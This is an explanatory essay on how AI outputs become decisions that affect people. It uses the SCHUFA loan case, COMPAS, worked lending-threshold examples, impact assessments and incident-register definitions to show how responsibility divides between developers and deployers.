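# AI Impacts, AI Harms, and How Responsibility Is Divided Between Developers and Deployers

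## The parties, the terms and the central claim

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, rank job candidates, flag suspected fraud and answer customers' questions. Often one company builds the system and another uses it, and the person whose loan or job is at stake may never have heard of the builder. When something goes wrong for that person, someone has to work out what part the AI played, whether the result counts as harm, and which company should have prevented it or should now pay. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, put the number of harms and near misses in one public register, the AI Incident Database, at more than 1,200 since November 2020.

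### A refused loan

A German case involved all the parties. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that sells information on consumers' creditworthiness. SCHUFA's main product is a score that gives the probability that a person will, for instance, repay a loan. The company calculates the score by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did.

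OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors behind the score and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the contractual decisions themselves. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost, and appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the central legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is the source for the facts here.

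SCHUFA is the developer here, the organisation that builds an AI model or system and supplies it. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own activity. OQ is the affected person, someone whose situation changes because the system is used, whether or not they interact with it themselves. The case concerned data protection law, so nobody had to decide whether SCHUFA's statistics count as AI, but the three roles are the same either way.

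The score is an output, which is anything a system produces, such as a label, a recommendation, text, an image or an action. The refusal is a decision, which is a choice, by a person or an automatic rule, that changes how someone is treated. Reliance means letting an output shape a decision, and it comes in degrees. A loan officer may look at the score and then set it aside, or the lender's software may reject everyone below a cut-off without anyone looking. The Wiesbaden court found that banks relied heavily on such scores and, when a consumer's score was too low, refused the loan in almost all cases.

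Lawmakers have not kept output and decision so separate. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, lists a system's outputs as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (European Commission, *Article 3*). A program that rejects an applicant by itself does produce something we can fairly call a decision. Even then, it helps to distinguish the number the model computes from the rule that converts it into a refusal, because different people may have chosen the model and the rule.

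The refusal also had an impact on OQ. An impact is any change, good or bad, that the use of an AI system brings about, so getting a loan because of a good score is an impact too. Harm is narrower and means a setback that leaves a person or group worse off than in some stated comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a mathematical form of one prominent account, on which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. By that test, the refusal harmed OQ if she would have repaid the loan comfortably, but perhaps not if she would have sunk into debt. There are competing definitions, and the AI Act does not choose among them. Article 3 contains 68 definitions, including one of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not define harm.

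### Roles follow from what an organisation does

"Developer" and "deployer" are better understood as two kinds of activity than as two kinds of company, since many companies do both. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and defines it as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that hires a contractor to build a scoring system and then runs it under the bank's name therefore fits both definitions, although none of its staff wrote the software.

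*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a position paper from the software industry association BSA, gives a similar example of a cybersecurity firm that is both developer and deployer because it develops software to monitor network traffic and then runs it on its own systems. Hoffmann points out that OpenAI is also both, since it built ChatGPT and operates it for the public.

The labels "developer" and "deployer" don't fit SCHUFA neatly. It sells scores but keeps the software, running its own model every time a lender asks about someone, so one could argue from the wording of Article 3 that it both develops and deploys the system. The lender relies on the score without operating the system. For the question of how OQ came to harm, though, the lender still fills the deployer's role, because it uses the score to decide whom to lend to.

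Roles can also change after a system leaves the developer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) sorts the actors under the Act into six categories, including importers and distributors, and traces how an organisation moves from one to another. Under *Recital 84*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, other parties in the supply chain count as the provider if certain conditions hold. The definitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

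A model is software that has learned from data to make predictions or generate content. It usually has no screen, buttons or workflow of its own. A system is the finished tool built around the model. BSA compares the model to an engine and the system to the car. Many supply chains involve more than two companies. One may develop the model, a second, the integrator, may build it into an application, and a third may use that application in its business. Some integrators do little more than connect the parts, while others retrain the model on their own data before selling the result. EU law calls a company that integrates a model into a system a "downstream provider", so for legal purposes an integrator is also a developer.

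Hoffmann uses the example of an insurance company's customer service chatbot. If OpenAI builds the chatbot on its language model GPT-5, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. If a small software firm instead licenses GPT-5 and builds the chatbot, the chain has three companies in it. When a customer gets a wrong answer about her cover, the mistake might then come from the model, the software firm's changes or the insurer's decision to let a chatbot answer that sort of question. The customer is both a user and an affected person, whereas OQ was only an affected person.

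The affected person is even less likely to know about suppliers further upstream. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says that firms that label data, rent out computing power or invest money also have responsibilities for AI. It sorts enterprises into three groups by activity but warns that the groups are neither rigid nor exclusive, because roles in the chain overlap.

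### Where the vocabulary comes from

Writing on these questions draws on three traditions. Impact assessment is the practice of anticipating a project's effects before it goes ahead. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this that generates examples of the harms a planned AI system might cause. In the business and human rights tradition, whose main text is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should look for the adverse impacts they cause, contribute to or are directly linked to through their business relationships. The OECD guidance applies that approach to AI. Research on algorithmic fairness measures how decisions and errors fall on different groups, for example whether men and women who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) belongs to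 this third tradition.

As a result the same party can go by several names.

| Source | Builds the system | Uses it in its own activity | Feels the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | provider | deployer | affected person |
| BSA | developer or integrator | deployer | consumer |
| OECD | enterprise in "Group 2" | user of the AI system | stakeholder |
| Scantamburlo and colleagues | prediction-modeler | decision-maker | decision subject |

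The OECD guidance and Hoffmann use "user" differently. In the OECD guidance, a user is a company such as OQ's lender, and "deploying" a system is grouped with building and distributing it. For Hoffmann, the user of a chatbot is the person typing into it.

### The central claim

An AI system's output harms nobody until a deployer relies on it for a decision. SCHUFA made roughly this argument when it told OQ that its partners made the decisions. A company like SCHUFA has an obvious commercial interest in this claim, but people without such an interest have defended it too. Scantamburlo and colleagues write that "a prediction, per se, has no impact", and that it can influence something only through a policy or a decision rule.

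They apply this even to COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Scantamburlo and colleagues do not dispute that a model's error rates can bear on discrimination, but they argue that the model itself does not discriminate against anyone, and that discrimination begins when judges use the scores to decide what happens to people.

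In its strongest form, the claim also covers automatic decisions. Suppose a bank's software rejects every applicant below a certain score and no employee sees the files. A defender of the claim would say the bank still relied on the output, because someone at the bank chose to reject applicants based on the score and set the cut-off. Another bank could buy the same scores and set a lower cut-off, or use them only to decide which files to review again, so the same score could lead to a different outcome for the applicant.

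This claim implies that every harm from an AI output can be traced to a deployer's decision, so a single clear case of harm without such a decision would refute it. Scantamburlo and colleagues make a narrower claim. They write about unfairness in systems that organisations use to make decisions about people or for them. They exclude recommender systems, where the person who receives the prediction makes her own choice.

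The claim is about how harm comes about, and someone can accept it and still hold the developer responsible. Scantamburlo and colleagues propose a scheme in which the decision-maker is responsible for the decisions and their consequences, but the people who build the model must deliver a meaningful and robust prediction and provide the information the decision-maker needs to treat people fairly. SCHUFA started from much the same premise but drew a conclusion more favourable to itself.

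### What hangs on it

Whether every harm has to pass through a deployer's decision matters for prevention. If it does, the deployer always has a chance to stop the harm, for example by moving the cut-off or having someone review the refusals, so there is a case for placing the main burden on deployers. But if some harms reach people by another route, no deployer is in a position to stop them, and prevention has to start with the developer.

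Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* summarises a discussion that the research programme AI Singapore held with people from industry, government and academia. It reports that developers want to market their models without taking on much liability for what deployers do with them, while deployers want to avoid liability for things they cannot control. Regulators hold banks directly liable for failures and biases in the AI the banks use, so banks have negotiated specific terms with their developers.

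Who should pay depends partly on what sort of supplier a developer is, and the participants in Singapore considered several comparisons. If a developer is like a supplier of raw materials, it might be liable only for the general soundness of the technology. If it is more like a manufacturer of components, whose design choices shape the final product, an injured consumer might be able to trace responsibility back to it. One participant also compared developers to schools, which are not responsible for what their graduates do, and this comparison is close to the central claim.

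Responsibility is harder to divide because developers and deployers know different things. BSA argues that each company's responsibilities should fit its role, because developers know how they built a system but generally not how others use it, while deployers know the use but typically have little insight into the training. BSA speaks for software companies, so one would expect it to resist duties that reach far beyond the sale, but its description of who knows what matches OQ's experience rather well. She wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation under the EU's rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not have given her one, because lenders generally do not have that information. The CJEU closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. When a score plays a determining role in whether a bank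 grants credit, producing the score already counts as an automated decision under those rules, and the company that calculated it must explain it.

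## From output to decision: how a prediction comes to affect someone

Scantamburlo and colleagues would distinguish a score from a refusal even in a case like OQ's, where the CJEU counted the score itself as a decision, mainly because people judge the two by different standards. A prediction is more or less accurate, which anyone can check by seeing who has repaid when the loan falls due. A refusal can be a good or bad choice, depending on what the bank wanted and how the refusal affected the applicant, but it can't be accurate or inaccurate.

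They see fairness as a matter of what happens to people, so they apply the word to the decision system, meaning the model together with the rule for acting on its output, rather than to the model alone. They do this because predictions have no direct impact and because different users can do different things with the same prediction. The second reason matters more. If one rule turns a model's scores into fair decisions and another turns the same scores into unfair ones, the scores alone can't determine whether anyone is treated fairly.

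### One score, several uses

Northpointe developed COMPAS, a criminal justice program, in the late 1990s to help corrections staff plan and manage cases, not to guide sentencing, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains that the software combines criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency into a score from one to ten. By 2016, ProPublica reported, courts were consulting such scores at every stage of a case, starting with the size of a defendant's bond.

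A prediction's accuracy is easier to check than its effect on people. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the tool's risk categories with what defendants did over the next two years. The tool predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time, but its predictions of violent reoffending were right only 20% of the time. These figures don't measure how the scores affected anyone.

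A high risk score might lead to one person losing their freedom and another getting help. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the example of the PCRA, a tool similar to COMPAS that US federal courts use to guide efforts to reduce a person's risk. A high PCRA score is therefore closer to a benefit. ProPublica found a racial disparity in COMPAS's errors, but to show that the disparity harmed people, we also need to know what the courts did with the high-risk label.

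Chouldechova fills the gap with a hypothetical policy under which everyone with a high-risk label gets a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Call the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk its false positive rate. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then

(longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (difference in false positive rates).

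To use invented figures, suppose the label adds 30 days in jail and the false positive rates for two groups are 40% and 20%. Non-reoffenders in the first group then spend six more days in jail on average than those in the second. This difference disappears if the label adds no days, as Scantamburlo and colleagues would expect, but otherwise it grows with the gap in error rates, which depend on both the model and the cut-off. Judges don't apply labels mechanically, however. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that such tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only a little, if at all.

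### The lender's threshold

The loan example in Scantamburlo and colleagues' paper makes the step from prediction to decision exact. Imagine a bank that cares only about money. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, a the bank's profit if she does, b its loss if she defaults, and c what it could earn by investing the money elsewhere. If the bank lends, it can expect to make

pa − (1 − p)b.

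If it refuses, it makes c. Lending therefore pays when pa − (1 − p)b > c. Multiplying out the bracket gives pa − b + pb > c, and collecting the terms in p gives p(a + b) > b + c. The bank should lend when

p > (b + c) / (a + b).

Only p comes from the model. The other three numbers depend on things the developer may not know, such as the interest rate, how much the bank can recover from a defaulter, and what else it could do with the money.

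Suppose two lenders buy the same scores, with invented figures for their gains and losses. Lender A makes 10 on a loan that is repaid and loses 40 on a default. Lender B charges more interest, so it makes 30 on a repaid loan, but it also loses 40 on a default. Neither would earn anything on the money by refusing the loan, so c is 0 for both. Lender A's threshold is therefore 40/50, or 0.80, and Lender B's is 40/70, or about 0.57. A refuses an applicant with a score of 0.75, and B lends to her. Neither has made a mistake, because A would lose an average of 2.5 on her loan and B would gain an average of 12.5.

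Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply to each lender, with these scores:

| Score | Older applicants | Younger applicants | A's expected profit per loan | B's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 30 | −10 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 40 | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 20 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 10 | 7.5 | 26.5 |

Lender A approves 70 older applicants and 30 younger ones, while Lender B approves everyone. Suppose too that the scores are calibrated in both groups, meaning that about 75% of people who score 0.75 repay, and likewise for the other scores. Then A lends to about 75% of the older applicants who would repay but only 36% of the younger ones who would, while B lends to all of them. If fairness means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their age, the same model is part of an unfair system at A and a fair one at B.

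B's even treatment is rather fragile. If B found another investment that earned 5, its threshold would rise to 45/70, or about 0.64. It would then approve 90 older applicants and 70 younger ones, even though neither the model nor the applicants had changed.

Lender A could close its gap without changing the model. If it accepted younger applicants from 0.75 upwards, it would approve 70 people in each group. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite proofs that, for several common measures of fairness, the most profitable rule that satisfies the measure uses a separate threshold for each group. Lowering the threshold for younger applicants would cut A's expected profit from 500 to 400, and about ten of the 40 extra borrowers would probably default, which might leave them worse off than if they had been refused. The law may not let a lender set thresholds by age.

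The formula also leaves out the borrower, since a, b and c all measure what the bank gains or loses. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) argues that a decision-maker who wants to be fair usually has to depart from the rule that best serves its own interests, and that to choose a suitable standard of fairness, it must also work out what each decision is worth to the people affected.

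### Choices the developer has already made

This argument is most convincing when the developer supplies only a probability. In Scantamburlo and colleagues' scheme, the decision-maker even tells the developer what to predict. A large bank can do that, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that many public bodies lack the data or staff to build their own model. They therefore use an existing one, whose target someone else has already chosen.

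Northpointe's documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", according to *Measurement and Fairness*. Whether someone is arrested depends on the police as well as on the person. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning, notes that racial bias affects where and how heavily police forces operate, which limits what can be learned by treating discrimination as a matter of classification alone. If officers patrol one neighbourhood much more than another, two people who behave identically can have different chances of counting as recidivists. A model that reproduces this difference will look accurate, because the developer checks it against the same arrests.

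Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. Hospitals and insurers want to offer extra care to the patients who need it most, but widely used tools predict future healthcare costs rather than need, because billing records contain costs. A seriously ill woman who rarely sees a doctor may cost very little and so get a low score. The hospital can lower its cut-off to include her, but it will then also offer extra care to everyone with a higher score.

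A defender of the argument can reply that the low score does not affect her until the hospital uses it. That seems right, so the example does not undermine the central claim about how harm occurs. The claim that only the decision system can be fair or unfair is harder to defend. A hospital that has only this score cannot find a cut-off that puts the sickest patients first. It would need other information or would have to stop using the score, so it seems reasonable to criticise the model itself, at least for this use.

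Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, defend a more general version of that criticism. They hold that predictive models answer to moral standards of their own, separate from the standards for decisions. A model is just, they argue, only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. Part of their case is that the alternative is circular. A bank wants to justify a refusal by pointing to the prediction, but if the prediction is good only because of the decisions it leads to, the bank has justified nothing. They would have developers test a model across a range of reasonable thresholds, and leave the actual threshold to whoever has the authority to set it. (Whether a mere belief about someone can wrong them is a further question, which Scantamburlo and colleagues set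 aside.)

Lazar and Stone are careful to say "avoidable" when they talk about underperformance, and COMPAS shows why. Northpointe defended its tool by showing that a given score went with about the same rate of reoffending among black and white defendants. Chouldechova confirmed this, roughly, on data about 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and then proved that unequal errors follow from it. Let r be the share of a group who reoffend, V the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right, and M the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then

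false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M).

In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were counted as reoffending. Suppose, using invented values, that in both groups 60% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend and the label misses 40% of those who reoffend. The false positive rates would then be about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Whenever two groups reoffend at different rates and the high-risk label is equally reliable for both, their false positive rates, their miss rates or both must differ. Moving a single cut-off can't remove this disparity while the label stays equally reliable. A more conscientious developer can't remove it either, unless the recorded difference in reoffending results from policing or bad data.

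*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that raised the overall two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. Chouldechova used the same processing, so her reoffending rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high. The error made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Developers often supply a threshold too. Northpointe sorts its scores into low, medium and high risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* describes how ProPublica counted medium and high together and Northpointe objected that this inflated the false positive rate. Northpointe therefore accepted that error rates depend partly on the choice of threshold. Some critics preferred a threshold of 7 to ProPublica's 4, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at 7 as well.

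The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), another American pretrial tool, comes closer to the division of labour that Scantamburlo and colleagues have in mind. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that the PSA's scores are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning them into a recommendation about release or bail, and judges are free to disagree with it. In a randomised trial in Utah, judges set cash bail despite a recommendation to release in 46.1% of the cases where they had the PSA. Liu and colleagues found, however, that a ready-made table for converting PSA scores into release conditions circulates widely, including on the tool's official website. They also found that the origin of the table's thresholds is unclear, so a jurisdiction that copies it adopts a decision rule without knowing the reasons for it.

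A yes/no output leaves the deployer with even less to decide, and Scantamburlo and colleagues concede that it is of little use to a decision-maker. Suppose the developer of the loan model reports only "will repay" or "will default" and draws the line at 0.5, a natural choice for minimizing errors. All 200 applicants would get "will repay". If Lender A followed that output, it would lend to everyone and turn its expected profit of 500 into a loss of 50. It could not identify the applicants above 0.80, because the developer discarded that information. The line at 0.5 treats turning away a good borrower and making a bad loan as equally costly, which is false for Lender A. The developer has made this judgment about consequences, perhaps without noticing.

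### When a good prediction leads to a bad decision

Research from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards studying the whole path from data to outcome. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into steps. Data about a person go into a model, which produces a risk score. A person or rule turns the score into an assessment, such as "at risk of dropping out". The assessment informs a decision, such as assigning a tutor, and the decision affects what happens to the student. The organisation sets a policy on who sees the scores and what actions they can take. Raji and colleagues agree with the central claim for organisations of this kind, arguing that a score can affect outcomes only by influencing decisions. Their earlier paper with Liu leaves out social media and online platforms, so neither work supports the claim for AI in general.

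They disagree that the deployer mostly needs an accurate forecast. A forecast is sometimes enough. Someone who knows that umbrellas keep people dry needs to know only whether it will rain, and the profit-minded bank is similar because it knows what it will gain or lose in either case. But a judge deciding on bail needs more than a forecast, because the judge does not know what effect bail will have.

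Imai and colleagues illustrate this by sorting defendants into four types: those who would stay out of trouble whether or not the judge set cash bail, those who would be arrested again either way, those who would be arrested again only without bail, and those who would be arrested again only with it. An ordinary risk score estimates only what happens without bail, so it can give the same high number to a defendant whom bail would keep out of trouble and to one who would be arrested again either way. Nobody can observe the same person's outcomes both with and without bail, so a score that accounts for bail's effect requires either an experiment or fairly strong assumptions.

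Organisations often help the people at highest risk, who may not be those who would benefit most. Liu and colleagues accept that putting the worst-off first is a defensible aim, but they want organisations to choose it openly rather than inherit it from a tool. Developers seldom build tools directly to serve the worst-off or to maximise benefit. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) criticises existing methods for building scoring systems because they optimise accuracy and leave the value of the resulting decisions for later evaluation.

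The results in education are mixed. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested that it had little or no effect. Because the studies had different designs, comparing them proves little by itself, but a warning is unlikely to help a student if the school has no effective support to offer.

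Using an accurate model can also make outcomes worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. Because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit more from it.

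In a hypothetical example, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive with treatment and 20% without. The new policy leaves six-month survival in the slow-growing group at 70% but lowers it in the fast-growing group from 40% to 20%. The policy has caused deaths, and the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

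It is hard to judge predictions only by accuracy and decisions only by consequences, because once people act on a prediction, their actions change the outcomes used to check it. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. If doctors treat a patient because a model predicts a heart attack, and the treatment works, the prediction turns out wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has changed nothing for patients.

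The damage can be hard to spot later. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, which uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model predicts a chance below 10% for stem-cell transplant patients, they stop getting ECMO and their survival may fall further. If the treatment improved in the meantime, the hospital would have no new cases to learn that from.

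### Tracing an output to its consequence

The following steps work for any output that an organisation uses to make a decision. The example is the applicant who scored 0.75.

1. Write down what the system produced and what it estimates. Here it is a probability of repayment. If the developer used a stand-in, such as arrests for crimes or costs for illness, note the difference.
2. Find the rule that turned the output into a category or a cut-off, and find out who chose it. Lender A worked out 0.80 from its own profits and losses. With a yes/no output, look for the rule inside the model.
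3. Identify the decision, who or what made it, and what else they could have done. A could have refused, lent, or asked for more information. If there is no decision to find, the effect came about some other way and these steps won't explain it.
4. Change one thing at a time. With a score of 0.85 and the same rule, the applicant would have had her loan from A. With the same score and B's rule, she would also have had it. Both the score and the rule made a difference, so an investigator should look at both.
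5. Compare what happened to her with what would have happened under the other decision. A's refusal cost her a loan from A, but if B lent to her the next day, the main effect may be the higher interest.
6. Check whether the decision affects the data. A will never learn whether she would have repaid, so if A uses only its own loans to check the model, it will learn nothing about people like her.

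## Telling an impact from a harm

Lender A's refusal had an impact on the applicant who scored 0.75, whether or not it harmed her. The word "impact" also has several technical meanings, and a company can perform well under one of them even when the people it deals with fare badly.

### What "impact" can mean

In the broadest sense, Lender B's approvals are impacts just as much as Lender A's refusals.

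People who carry out impact assessments mean something narrower by "impact". In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues studied how the practice developed in fields such as environmental protection and public finance, and concluded that an impact is a construct: a measure the parties agree on so that the organisation can be held to account. Impacts are standard measures that work across many places and projects, while harms depend on the circumstances of the people who suffer them. A measured impact is therefore a proxy for a harm, much as arrests were a proxy for crimes in COMPAS.

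In the business and human rights tradition, an "adverse impact" is much closer to harm. The term roughly means that something a company does or is connected to takes away or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a right, such as privacy or a livelihood.

American employment law uses the same phrase, "adverse impact", for a gap between two percentages. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact when the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants. The ratio is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70, which is below the threshold. If the employer hired 40 women instead, the ratio would be 0.80, which meets it.

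A low ratio doesn't settle the matter. A heading in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) states that a procedure with adverse impact "constitutes discrimination unless justified", so the employer can still try to show that the procedure is related to the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces these rules, and the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how they may apply to hiring tools that use AI. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work.)

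A hiring process can have one kind of adverse impact without the other. If an employer's software reads applicants' private messages and then selects men and women at equal rates, it passes the four-fifths test but plainly interferes with applicants' privacy. Another employer might select women at 75% of the rate for men because the job requires a licence that fewer women hold. This process fails the test, perhaps without violating anyone's rights.

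The rule covers hiring rather than lending, and it doesn't cover age, but its calculation also works for the two lenders. The ratio of younger to older applicants' approval rates is 30/70, or 0.43, for Lender A and 1 for Lender B. Once B raises its threshold to 0.64, its ratio drops to 70/90, or 0.78, and B fails the rule.

The EEOC wants to rescind the federal guidelines from the 1970s that contain the four-fifths rule. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but that none had yet appeared. Other agencies could keep using the guidelines. Disparate impact can't be measured without data, but the EEOC has also voted 2–1 to propose ending a requirement that employers report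 the make-up of their workforce, according to the law firm Seyfarth. One commissioner objected, defending such data as a way to find disparate impact.

### How measured impacts drift from what people undergo

An environmental impact assessment might compare the expected level of a pollutant in a river with and without a proposed factory. The assessment is meant to prevent harm to people, who might fall ill, lose their crops or no longer be able to enjoy the river. Metcalf and colleagues point out that connecting the pollutant level to these harms takes several kinds of expertise. A chemist may know how a toxin moves through groundwater, but a clinician is needed to explain what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist to explain how it affects children's learning. If one of these links is wrong, a factory can stay within the permitted level and still hurt people. Something similar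 happened with lead, which turned out to affect children's cognition and behaviour at levels regulators had once permitted.

Metcalf and colleagues discuss a 2018 assessment of Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar, which the company carried out with a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants followed the UN's human rights standards and found actual impacts on security, privacy, freedom of expression and other rights. One impact on security was that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. According to the paper, the consultants mentioned genocide only twice, both times while describing what Facebook had done or could do to help, and didn't mention the refugee crisis.

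The consultants picked a relevant right, but the impact they recorded under it describes how Facebook moderates accounts. Someone could check it, and Facebook could fix it, without learning what had happened to any refugee. The assessment was still useful because, together with public pressure, it led Facebook to remove pages and accounts linked to the military, including those of the commander-in-chief. But it shows why "adverse impact" in the human rights sense is close to harm but not the same. The standards are about people losing their rights, yet an assessor can apply them faithfully and produce a list of product weaknesses.

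The other case is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate in person. It predicts whether someone will report the child again if the county doesn't investigate, and whether the child will end up in foster care if it does. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whose criticism Metcalf and colleagues take up, objected that neither outcome is itself abuse. Another report depends on someone deciding to make one, and foster care is a decision by the authorities. A child whom nobody reports counts as safe in the model, however bad things are at home. Eubanks also argued that the tool learns from the records of an unfair system and so predicts what that system would do next.

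Allegheny is weaker evidence about impact assessment than Myanmar, because no law required the county to assess the tool and the gap is in what the model predicts. But an assessment would have the same gap if the assessor judged the tool by how well it predicts foster placements. The assessor would then rate the tool highly for repeating past placements, including mistaken ones.

The impacts that assessors find differ from the harms people suffer partly because some impacts are easier to measure. Researchers have good methods for measuring error rates, unrepresentative data and gaps between demographic groups, so assessors are most likely to find these impacts. In the United States, the research has concentrated on the groups that Title VII protects, which Metcalf and colleagues attribute partly to companies' wish to limit their liability. They also think the people who suffer most are the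 least likely to show up in the measurements because they have the least say in what gets measured.

Drift gets worse once an organisation has a target to hit. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it. A bank that has to report equal approval rates can achieve them by lending to people who are likely to default.

It is hard to tell from inside an assessment whether it has missed something, because assessors find harms by doing the assessment and then judge it adequate because it found the harms. Metcalf and colleagues call this circle the assessor's regress, and they don't think a better metric can break it. They want people with different expertise, including those the system affects, to agree on what to measure, and they want an outside body with the power to demand changes. They don't object to measurement itself, but they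 want measured impacts to stay as close as possible to the harms.

### How incident registers define harm

People who compile registers of AI incidents start with something bad that has happened or nearly happened. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework that CSET uses. Under its definition, an AI harm occurs when a person, place or thing experiences harm, or potential harm, that is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. A clear chain of events must connect what the AI did to the harm, and the harm must be one that would not have occurred without it, so it is not enough that AI was part of a system that caused harm.

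Hoffmann and Frase distinguish a harm event, where harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, where it didn't but reasonably could have. A near-miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent, as when a self-driving car stops just short of a pedestrian. They also separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering or a damaged reputation. If a small child watches a violent video on YouTube, a bystander may see the child cry but can't directly observe the psychological harm, which may occur even if the child doesn't cry. One incident can involve both kinds. A Dutch tax authority system wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud, and many fell into debt, a tangible harm, when the authority stopped their payments. Hoffmann and Frase treat discriminatory treatment, such as the system's disproportionate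 suspicion of immigrant families, as a separate category.

They separate tangible harms, such as a broken arm, from intangible ones, such as humiliation, because people agree much more readily about tangible harm, which makes the data on it more consistent. An analyst who relies on this data risks missing most of the intangible harm.

The OECD instead distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, a violation of human rights, disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD therefore classes a near-miss as only a hazard, although CSET counts it as a kind of "AI harm".

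The OECD's definition also includes harms to which AI leads "indirectly", while CSET's requires a direct link. Suppose a bank closes its only branch in a town because a model forecasts low demand, and a pensioner who can't bank online then borrows from a loan shark. This could fall under the OECD's definition but probably not CSET's. Such differences make counts hard to compare. Hoffmann and Frase note that two major public registers both show a steep rise in incidents but have considerably different totals, probably because they define and collect harms differently.

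### Worse off than what?

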